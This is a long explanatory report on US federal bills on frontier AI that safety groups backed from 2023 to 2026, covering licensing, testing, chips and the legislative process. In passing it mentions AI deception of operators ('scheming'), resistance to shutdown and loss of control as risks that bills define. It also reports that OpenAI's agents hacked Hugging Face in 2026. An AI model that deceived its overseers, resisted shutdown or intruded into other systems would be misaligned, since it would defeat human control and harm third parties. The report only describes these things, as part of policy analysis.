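# Federal frontier AI bills backed by safety groups, 2023 to 2025, and what became of them

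## Background: the groups, the bills and the route through Congress

Between 2023 and 2025, members of the United States Congress introduced a series of bills on the most capable AI systems. A handful of advocacy groups concerned mainly with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, usually called safety groups, helped write some of these bills and endorsed or lobbied for others. Some of the bills would require developers to test their models, or get permission, before release. Others would protect employees who report dangers, track exported chips, settle who pays when an AI system does harm, or deal with nuclear and biological weapons.

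As of 4 December 2026, there was no sign that any of the bills had become law on its own. The Chip Security Act had come closest, through the annual defense bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed to be included in the final package. Her sources spoke anonymously, the text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass it.

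### What counts as frontier AI

Lawmakers use "frontier" for the most capable current general-purpose models. Which models qualify changes every few months, so a bill needs a measure that a regulator or court can apply. This is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, the figure used in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Other proposals use the cost of training or the developer's revenue, which spares universities and small firms.

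These numbers are useful because a developer can work out all of them before releasing anything. But they measure size, which is only a rough guide to danger because better training methods let later models do the same things with less compute. Some newer bills therefore define the systems they cover by what those systems can do. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one of them, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorization, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The drawback is that somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it.

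### Why the groups went to Congress

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by May 2023 its chief executive was telling a Senate subcommittee that the most powerful models ought to need a license. Safety groups saw an opening in Congress, though some put their effort into state legislatures, standards bodies or international talks. Tristan Williams, a former staff member of one of the groups, makes the case for Congress most plainly in the 2025 essay *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*. Williams argues that only Congress is strong enough to overrule companies worth many billions of dollars and can make decisions that last until the dangerous systems arrive. Executive orders can be undone more quickly, as President Trump showed when he revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025.

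This durability also worries skeptics, because Congress rarely repeals a law outright and a badly designed one could stay in force for decades. They also worry that clumsy advocacy could turn AI safety into a partisan cause. Williams concedes both risks but answers that drafters can add expiry dates and that AI was going to enter party politics anyway.

Congressional staffers' lack of time was a more practical obstacle. One advocate estimates that the average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. That is a guess from someone with a case to make, but it explains why the groups spent so much of their time on introductory meetings and briefings.

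### The groups

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) aimed "to directly convince Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation", according to its director, Jason Green-Lowe. Its model law combined licensing with independent audits. The group held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and closed in 2025, when it ran out of money.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. The fund focuses on national security, and above all on chips. It wants checks on where chips are located and more capacity for the Commerce Department bureau that licenses exports.

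Encode began as a student movement and is still partly a grassroots group, though it now also works on the annual defense bill. It co-sponsored SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by former congressman Brad Carson, has the largest Washington team of the six groups and works on present-day harms as well as catastrophic ones. Large grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy have paid for much of its work, according to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*.

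The Future of Life Institute (FLI) became widely known in March 2023 for an open letter that asked developers to pause the training of the largest models for six months. A very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, allows FLI to do its own lobbying and to fund other groups, including Encode.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, has worked on the risks of superintelligent AI since the early 2000s and now argues for an international halt to its development. Its technical governance team studies how governments could verify and enforce such a halt. Most of the bills that members of Congress introduced had quite different aims.

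Williams estimates that about $20 million a year goes to direct advocacy, or about 2.5 percent of all spending on AI safety, but says the true share could be anywhere from 1 to 15 percent.

### Drafting, endorsing and lobbying

To say that a group "backed" a bill can mean three things, and the public evidence for them is uneven.

Drafting means that the group wrote some of the text or proposed edits that a member's office accepted. It leaves the least evidence, because a bill names only the members who introduce it. The evidence is usually the group's own account or thanks in a sponsor's press release. Williams reports in an essay that congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills in three cases. The changes included wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for its officials. The essay does not name the bills, so outsiders cannot check the claim against the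 text. CAIP also wrote complete model bills, including ones on whistleblowers and cybersecurity, but a model bill has no standing until a member introduces it.

Endorsing means supporting a bill by name in public, and it is well documented in press releases, open letters, and lists published by sponsors and committees. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), a page on a bill to establish a federal center for AI research and evaluation, lists ARI and CAIP as endorsers, along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and a technology trade association. An endorsement from a safety group is therefore weak evidence that a bill is distinctively a safety-group bill. Endorsing also takes little effort, and a group may endorse a bill it thinks merely harmless. An endorsement is stronger evidence when the group is the only one listed, as CAIP was in 2024 for the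 Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a biosecurity bill.

Lobbying means contacting members of Congress, their staff or other officials to influence a decision. Organizations that do enough of it must file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, listing the amount spent, the bills or topics, and whether the lobbyists approached the House, the Senate or an agency. The form doesn't ask which position the organization took, so a filing that names the Chip Security Act might come from a group that wants chips tracked or from a chipmaker that doesn't. Tax law lets ordinary charities lobby only within limits, while "social welfare" organizations under section 501(c)(4) may lobby freely but cannot offer donors a tax deduction, which is why the Center for AI Safety has a separate Action Fund.

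Even a group with a good record in all three categories may have had no effect. When asked about CAIP's impact, Williams says "we don't really know".

### How a bill moves, and where it can stop

Suppose a senator introduces an imaginary Model Testing Act, which would require developers to test large models before release. The bill gets a number with the prefix S., while House bills get H.R. Often another member introduces a companion bill in the other chamber on the same day.

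Each bill then goes to the committee with authority over its subject, which the parliamentarians may judge to be something other than AI. The Senate sent the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions because the bill is about employment. The House sent the *Chip Security Act* (2025) to its Foreign Affairs Committee because the bill deals with exports, which the Banking Committee handles in the Senate. A broad bill may fare worse because several committees can have authority over it. The House divided the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* among four committees, each responsible for the parts within its jurisdiction.

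Most bills never get out of committee. The committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing, where witnesses testify, or a markup, where members amend the text and vote. Having supporters on the committee helps. When Senator Marsha Blackburn cosponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in March 2026, Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said that her seat on the Commerce Committee might be enough to get the bill considered, unless industry opposition stopped it. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, she was the only one of the committee's 28 members to have signed on.

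If the committee approves the bill at markup, it orders the bill reported to the full chamber. The text may have changed completely by then. According to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 "in the nature of a substitute", with a new text in place of the old one. The Congressional Budget Office then estimates the bill's cost. Its *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), published five weeks after the committee vote, put the cost at $12 million through 2031.

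A committee can order a bill reported months before it actually reports it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill on AI standards and evaluation, on 31 July 2024, according to AIP's *Future of AI Innovation Act*. The bill had eight cosponsors: four Republicans, three Democrats and an independent. Maria Cantwell, the committee's chair and the bill's sponsor, formally reported it on 18 December, 16 days before that Congress ended, according to the official record of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* gives the same two dates for a bill by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar.

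The House majority controls the chamber's agenda and can pass bills with a simple majority. Uncontroversial bills can take a faster route that limits debate, bars floor amendments and requires two thirds of the votes. The fastest way to pass a bill in the Senate is unanimous consent. The party leaders ask every senator's office whether anyone objects, and if nobody does, the bill passes in seconds without a roll call. A single objection blocks this route but does not defeat the bill. The majority leader must then decide whether the bill is worth several days of floor time.

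The Senate spends those days on cloture, the vote to end debate, which for legislation takes 60 of the 100 senators. The leader may need it twice, first to take the bill up and then to finish it. On 14 July 2026 senators voted 50 to 46 to begin debate on their defense bill, but the motion failed because it needed 60 votes, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Bills with support in both parties can get 60 votes. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits and data centers, according to Crowell & Moring.

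After passing the Senate, our imaginary act would start again in the House, usually with another committee. Both chambers have to pass identical text before the bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Members with a small bill and little time often try to avoid this process by attaching their bill to one that Congress will pass anyway, especially the defense bill.

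A Congress lasts two years and, under the Constitution, ends at noon on 3 January. A bill carries over from the first year to the second, but it lapses if it has not become law by the end of the Congress, even if one chamber has passed it. A member who still wants the bill must reintroduce it in the next Congress, where it gets a new number and is referred to committee again. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and the 119th ends on 3 January 2027.

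The leadership will change this time as well, because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. They will choose the committee chairs, but they will have 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, four short of the 60 votes needed for cloture.

### The main bills

The table covers the main bills on developers, testing, liability and chips. Its entries for the 118th Congress draw on official records, Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* and LegiList's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. For several later bills, the latest status comes from the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which can be out of date. In June 2026 it still listed the Chip Security Act as "Introduced", almost three months after the committee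 vote. A dash means that these records leave a point open, not that the groups opposed or ignored the bill.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Safety-group support on record | Committee | Furthest point reached | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, S. 3312 | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | — | Senate Commerce | Reported to the Senate, 18 December 2024 | Died 3 January 2025 |
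| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 4178 | Cantwell (D), Young (R) | — | Senate Commerce | Reported to the Senate, 18 December 2024 | Died 3 January 2025 |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497 | Obernolte (R), Lieu (D) | ARI and CAIP endorsed it | House Science | Ordered reported by voice vote, 11 September 2024 | Died 3 January 2025 |
| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, H.R. 9720 | Ross (D) | — | House Science | Ordered reported by voice vote, 25 September 2024 | Died 3 January 2025 |
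| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792 / H.R. 3460 | Grassley (R), Obernolte (R) | CAIP wrote model text on the same subject | Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Referral, 15 May 2025 | Pending in June 2026, per Steptoe |
| Chip Security Act, S. 1705 / H.R. 3447 | Cotton (R), Huizenga (R) | CAIS Action Fund supports location verification | Senate Banking; House Foreign Affairs | Ordered reported in the House 42–0, 26 March 2026 | Cleared for the final defense bill on 3 December 2026, per Eastland |
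| RISE Act, S. 2081 | Lummis (R) | — | — | Introduced, 2025 | Pending in June 2026, per Steptoe |
| AI LEAD Act, S. 2937 | Durbin (D), Hawley (R) | — | — | Introduced, 2025 | Pending in June 2026, per Steptoe |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | — | Senate Commerce | Referral, 29 September 2025 | In committee in June 2026, per LegisLetter |

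## Licensing and risk-tier proposals of 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a licensing system for AI. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee that had heard OpenAI's chief executive call for licenses that May, and Hawley was its senior Republican. By the end of 2024, two other groups of senators had proposed alternatives. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar wanted to regulate AI systems according to their use and let companies certify themselves. Mitt Romney's group wanted a federal office to review only the largest models, and only for a short list of extreme dangers.

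### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023. It outlined what a bill should do but included no statutory text. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections", according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

The license requirement covered "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition, as quoted by DailyAI in *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023). A small firm selling face-recognition software would therefore have needed a license, as would OpenAI. The outline set no compute threshold, so the bill's drafters would have had to define "sophisticated".

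Applicants would have to test their models before deployment, as Infradapt's *Senators Call for Government Oversight and Licensing of ChatGPT-Level AI* (2023) explained. An independent oversight body would grant the licenses and could audit applicants, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. But the outline also used the word "register", and the law firm Akin Gump described the duty as registration in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). Registration only requires a company to tell the government what it is doing, whereas a licensing body can refuse permission.

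The senators named no fines. The oversight body would enforce the rules, and people harmed by an AI system could sue the company for privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other injuries. The outline would also make clear that Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post, doesn't protect AI companies.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. His subcommittee held a hearing on the framework on 12 September, but no one introduced a bill to create the licensing body before the 118th Congress ended. When the two senators returned to the subject in 2025, they proposed mandatory testing instead of licensing. The Center for AI Policy published a complete model licensing bill in 2024, but no member of Congress introduced it.

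### The Thune-Klobuchar bill

Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* on 15 November 2023. It was one of the first bills with actual text for regulating AI testing and use across industries, according to Inside Global Tech's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Introduce New AI Transparency Legislation* (2023). It eventually had eight sponsors, four from each party.

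The bill ignored training compute and asked what people would use a system for:

| Category | Systems covered | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI on public platforms | Websites and apps that show users AI-generated content, with an exemption for small firms | Tell users about it |
| High-impact | Systems built to make decisions about access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care or insurance | Report to the Commerce Department before deployment and every year after |
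| Critical-impact | Systems used in collecting biometric data without consent, running critical infrastructure, or criminal justice | Assess the risks at least 30 days before public release and every two years after; certify that the system meets federal test standards |

Most of these duties fell on the deployer, the company that puts a system to use. The developer of the underlying model had to give deployers the information they needed to comply, such as the model's training data sources and known risks, but could withhold trade secrets.

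A system also had to pose a "significant risk" to safety or constitutional rights to count as high-impact or critical-impact. The 2023 text defined this as a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability and long-duration risk. Read literally, that excludes an unlikely catastrophe, which is what the safety groups worry about most. The version that the Commerce Committee approved in 2024 made these criteria alternatives, so severe harm could qualify even if it was improbable.

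The company would assess and certify its own systems. The Commerce Department would write the test standards after consulting an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities and nonprofits. The department would have a year to produce a plan for this work and could not issue standards until the plan was finished. In the 2023 text, a company had 90 days after finishing its risk assessment to submit a report. If it finished the assessment 30 days before releasing a system, it could submit the report two months after the release. The text also barred the department from blocking a release because of the report's contents.

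The bill set the maximum fine for a violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved, whichever was greater. The Commerce Secretary could forbid a company to deploy a critical-impact system only if the company had deliberately broken the law.

This restraint appealed to conservatives, including the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that praised the bill as narrowly targeted. In a statement from his office, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024), Thune spoke of setting "basic rules of the road" while limiting government intervention.

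The committee voted on 31 July 2024 to send the bill to the full Senate with a substitute text, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). The bill reached the Senate's calendar of measures ready for debate only in December, as number 723, and died there when the 118th Congress ended.

#### The revival of September 2026

By 2026 Thune was majority leader and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the Commerce Committee. In September they were working with Klobuchar to revise the 2023 bill, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* OpenAI's agents had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, that summer, and several heads of AI companies had just called for slower development.

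The proposal under discussion differed greatly from the original. It applied to the most capable models, whatever their use, and gave developers a "duty of care" to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. A few days later, Reuters added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. Both reports relied on unnamed aides and lobbyists, and the details were still changing. If the reports were right, a bill that had once forbidden the Commerce Department to stop a release after reviewing it was turning into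 something close to licensing.

On 10 September Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026), she described renewed disagreement over how far it should go. President Trump then suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, and by 29 September the talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz told Everett and Gold for *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). He added that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. In November he was talking about the next Congress instead, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

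### The Romney group's framework and bill

Senators Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, a Maine independent, published a framework in April 2024. It addressed the risks that AI would help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out major cyberattacks, and did not cover bias, privacy or jobs. Its rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in one of those four risk areas.

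Under the framework, developers would tell the government before starting a large training run, protect the model from theft, and get a license before releasing it. Licenses could be tiered, so that a low-risk model might be released freely and a dangerous one only to vetted customers. The senators did not decide who should run the system but listed a new agency, an existing department, and a coordinating body as options.

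By December the senators had chosen the Commerce Department. Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* on 19 December 2024 with his three partners and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. The sponsors based the bill on the April framework, according to a release from Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office under a Senate-confirmed official. It also added radiological weapons to the list of dangers.

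The office would write a "take-home test" that developers could use to check their own models for extreme risks, and it would work with the AI Safety Institute on technical advice, according to FedScoop (2024). The bill also required developers to follow standards for cybersecurity and for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. It prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to the summary in *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals. A ban on deploying a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to train could cost a company far more than the $300,000 fine in Thune and Klobuchar's bill.

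Two safety groups welcomed the Romney-led bill. The Center for AI Policy's director called it the first federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI, in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*. Americans for Responsible Innovation described it as the first detailed legislation devoted only to the extreme risks of frontier models, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. These endorsements are better evidence of a shared agenda than the groups' support for the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, because large AI companies also endorsed that act.

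Romney introduced the bill with 15 days left in the Congress, including Christmas, so the Commerce Committee had no realistic chance to hold a hearing or a markup. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) lists no action after introduction. Romney was also retiring, so he could not reintroduce the bill himself in January. Introducing it so late mainly put the names of five sponsors on the public record, along with a finished text that a later sponsor could reintroduce.

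### One model under the three designs

A hypothetical company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The company's tests suggest that the model could give real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. The company plans to offer the model as a chatbot, and a bank wants to build a loan-approval system on it.

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would require a company to get a license for any model at least as sophisticated as GPT-4. The company would have to test the model first, and the oversight body could audit the company and refuse the license. The outline doesn't define how much help with a virus is too much, so the decision would depend heavily on who ran the body.

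Under Thune and Klobuchar's bill, the chatbot counts as an ordinary website with generative AI on it, so the company must post a notice. The virus finding doesn't change this, because giving people advice about biology isn't one of the listed uses. If the bank's system meets the test for significant risk, the bank must send the Commerce Department a report before using it and another every year, and the company must give the bank the information it needs.

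The Romney group's bill would treat the two systems in almost the opposite way. The model is well above the April framework's threshold, and biological weapons are one of the dangers the review office looks for, so the company might not be able to release it. The bill would not restrict the bank's loan system, even if it treated applicants very unfairly.

If the company found better methods and trained a model with the same abilities using only 5 × 10^25 operations, it would still need a license under the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, but the model would fall below the Romney group's threshold.

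### The argument over licensing

Supporters of licensing want the government to check a model before it can do damage. Fines and lawsuits come afterwards, and they work reasonably well when money can repair the harm and the company can afford to pay. In an epidemic, money may not repair the harm, and the company may not be able to pay. Supporters can also point to the developers' own fears. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). They argue that a person who believes this should not be the only one deciding whether to release the next model.

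Critics suspect that licensing would favor the biggest companies. An application takes lawyers and testers, whom OpenAI can afford more easily than a startup can, and OpenAI had itself called for licensing. The industry might also control the agency, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. Supporters reply that a high compute threshold exempts nearly every startup. Blumenthal and Hawley also called for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. A threshold addresses the concern about costs well, though the Blumenthal-Hawley framework didn't include one. Conflict-of-interest rules address the concern about industry control less well, because stricter rules make it harder to hire people who know the technology.

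Licensing is harder to apply to open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can run or alter the model. JD Supra's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI* noted that such models complicated the debate about licensing. A developer can't monitor thousands of strangers or withdraw a model from their computers, so an agency that required either would in effect be banning open release. Researchers and small firms that depend on free models would lose the most. Supporters of licensing say that models should be checked before publication because nobody can recall them afterward. The Romney group's tiers offered a compromise, with open release for models that passed the checks and restrictions for those that didn't. Whether this is acceptable depends on how many models would fail, and in 2024 nobody had tests good enough to tell.

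Licensing also drew a complaint about expertise. A licensing agency must reject some applicants and defend its reasons in court, so it needs tests that reliably separate dangerous models from safe ones. The executive director of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software. But CSET also pointed out that someone would first have to define the requirements for a license. An agency that started too early could delay harmless models and approve dangerous ones.

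Supporters answer that the government would develop expertise once it had the responsibility, and that the AI Safety Institute already gave it a place to start. The Frontier Act, a House bill of July 2026, would offer another way around the shortage of expertise by letting a Commerce Department official license independent organizations to assess AI companies. Waiting would also make oversight harder because models are becoming more powerful, according to Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits.

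The lack of expertise is the most serious of these objections, because drafters can word a bill to limit the damage to startups and open models, but they can't create good tests that way. The objection also applies to Thune and Klobuchar's bill, since a company can certify that it meets a federal test standard only if the government knows enough to write one.

### Schumer's forums and the Senate calendar

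All three groups of senators worked alongside a separate effort by Chuck Schumer of New York, then the majority leader, who controlled the Senate's floor schedule. Schumer wanted senators to learn about AI before they legislated, and he organized nine "AI Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and advocates. The forums were closed to the press and the public. The first took place on 13 September 2023, the day after Blumenthal and Hawley's hearing, and the last in December.

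In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a "roadmap" based on the forums. It called for at least $32 billion a year in nonmilitary spending on AI and asked the committees to work out when the government should require testing before release. It contained no bill and did not endorse any of the regulatory designs already proposed.

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, two advocates of AI regulation, partly blame the closed-door sessions for what followed. They argue that without public hearings, neither reporters nor voters understood the proposals or the need to act. They are hardly neutral, having made the same complaint to Schumer in a June 2023 letter with Encode Justice (now Encode). Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

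The dates support only the narrower claim that the forums and the roadmap left less time to pass a bill. The forums took up the autumn of 2023, when Blumenthal had hoped to finish his bill, and the roadmap sent the subject back to the committees less than six months before an election. The Commerce Committee approved Thune and Klobuchar's bill eleven weeks after the roadmap came out, just before the August recess. That left only a few working weeks before the election and a crowded lame-duck session after it. But the forums didn't stop Blumenthal and Hawley from writing a bill. Nor do the forums explain why the Commerce Committee took until December to report the bill it had approved in July.

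John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who cosponsored Thune and Klobuchar's bill, said of his party's reputation on AI in November 2026, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything." Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, and he will control the floor schedule again in January.

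## Mandatory federal testing before release: the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Two years after they proposed licensing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a full bill, S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department and bar developers of the largest models from releasing them without taking part. Readers of the bill disagree about whether this amounts to requiring government approval.

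### What the bill requires

The bill, as posted on the U.S. Congress website, covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution, which needs both chambers and normally the president's signature. The Secretary therefore could not quickly add a dangerous model just below the threshold, or exempt harmless ones once training runs of that size became routine.

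Developers would have to join the program and give the department, on request, whatever it needed to run the program. That could include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs the model, and details of its design and training, which together would let anyone who obtained them copy the product.

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program, which would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers weaponization by an enemy of the United States, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people running it. It also covers serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets, which is hard to measure in laboratory tests.

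The definition of loss of control is so broad that it includes any system operating beyond the scope its operators intended, such as an airline's chatbot that helps a customer with algebra homework. Because S. 2938 only requires the department to measure such incidents, the likely result is messy data, but the same definition would be a serious flaw in a law that punished them.

Testers would have to attack a model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers were likely to, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals or spies. Outside organizations would also assess models under classified conditions where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks and safety measures the tests identified.

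The ban on deployment covers selling a model, publishing its weights, or giving outsiders any other access to it, but a company could still use the model internally. The ban has no start date of its own and no exception for models already on sale. A company that kept offering an existing model might therefore break the law on the day of enactment, up to 90 days before there was a program to join. Committees usually fix problems like this at markup.

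Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. If the program opened on the last permitted day, it would have 270 days to test models and draw conclusions before the plan was due. The plan would recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and would outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The program would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The Secretary would update the plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

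### What $1 million a day would mean

A company that refused to take part in the testing, or released a model without doing so, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $30 million over 30 days. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is about $178 million a day, so 30 days of minimum fines would equal roughly four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

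The same fine would hurt a smaller developer far more. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day and would lose nearly three quarters of it. A penalty based on revenue would avoid this imbalance.

The $1 million fine is a minimum. The bill sets no maximum and gives courts no guidance on when to go higher. It also does not name an official to collect the fine or give the department power to take a model offline. A very rich company could in theory pay the fine and keep selling, though it might lose government contracts and customers for openly breaking a federal law.

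### Data gathering or government approval?

The sponsors presented the program mainly as a way to learn about the risks. A memo they gave Axios for *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* described a program that would "collect data on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents". Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* described a much stricter program, under which developers could not release a model until it met the bill's safety criteria and would pay fines for operating without government clearance.

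The bill sets no criteria that a model must meet in testing. A developer complies by taking part and handing over what the department asks for, and the ban on deployment applies only if it fails in one of those duties. No clause lets the Secretary reject a model because of its test results.

The company from the previous section, whose model used 3 × 10^26 operations and might help someone make a dangerous virus, would have to give the department the model for testing. Even if the department's report confirmed the danger, the company could release the model without breaking this law. But a rival that refused to hand over its training data could not release its model, even if that model were perfectly safe.

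But the bill doesn't define "participate." It could mean signing up or waiting until the department finishes testing, which has no deadline. The department could also keep asking for more material, since the only limit is that the material must be necessary for the program. A hostile or understaffed department could delay a release for months without formally refusing it.

Coyle (2025), in *Review*, makes the skeptics' case more carefully. He accepts that the bill gives the Energy Department no power to regulate developers, but calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" because it compels disclosure and imposes fines. He also thinks it would certainly grow into active regulation, and notes that nothing in the text forbids this. That last point is weak, because an agency needs authority from Congress to regulate, even if the bill doesn't forbid it. His prediction is more plausible, since the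 bill requires a plan that covers licensing.

As worded, S. 2938 would require disclosure and testing, with an approval system as a possible next step. Setting a deadline for the tests and defining "participate" would remove most of the doubt about this reading.

### The Energy Department, the weights and the money

The Commerce Department already had an institute for testing AI models, now called CAISI, but the senators chose the Energy Department. They did not explain why in their statements to Axios. One likely reason is that the Energy Department owns the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, so it has powerful computers and long experience handling secrets. Both would help with the classified tests the bill requires.

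The choice also has drawbacks. A second testing program would compete with Commerce for the few people who can do this work. The Energy Department also promotes AI. It leads the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the program by July 2026. Promoting AI gives the department expertise but also a reason to keep developers happy.

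The program could end up holding the weights of every leading American model, whichever agency ran it. Developers can't disable weights once they are stolen, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them. Coyle adds that the bill does not stop the department from sharing what companies submit, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. The worry about that act is probably exaggerated, because it already exempts trade secrets and classified information. Theft by a foreign government or a dishonest employee is a bigger danger. The department could reduce that risk by testing models on the developers' own computers, which the bill allows but does not require.

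Coyle also points out that the bill provides no new money. Skilled red teams are expensive, so the department would have to take funds from other work or ask Congress for a separate appropriation. Without that money, a backlog of unreleased models would build up if "participate" means finishing the tests. If developers only have to answer requests, the department would request little from them and learn little about their models.

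### What the safety groups praised and faulted

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the bill without reservation. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, calling it "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails". Carson contrasted it with the previous year's debate over whether to do away with rules for the AI industry. He did not mention the fine, the weights or the missing budget in the statement.

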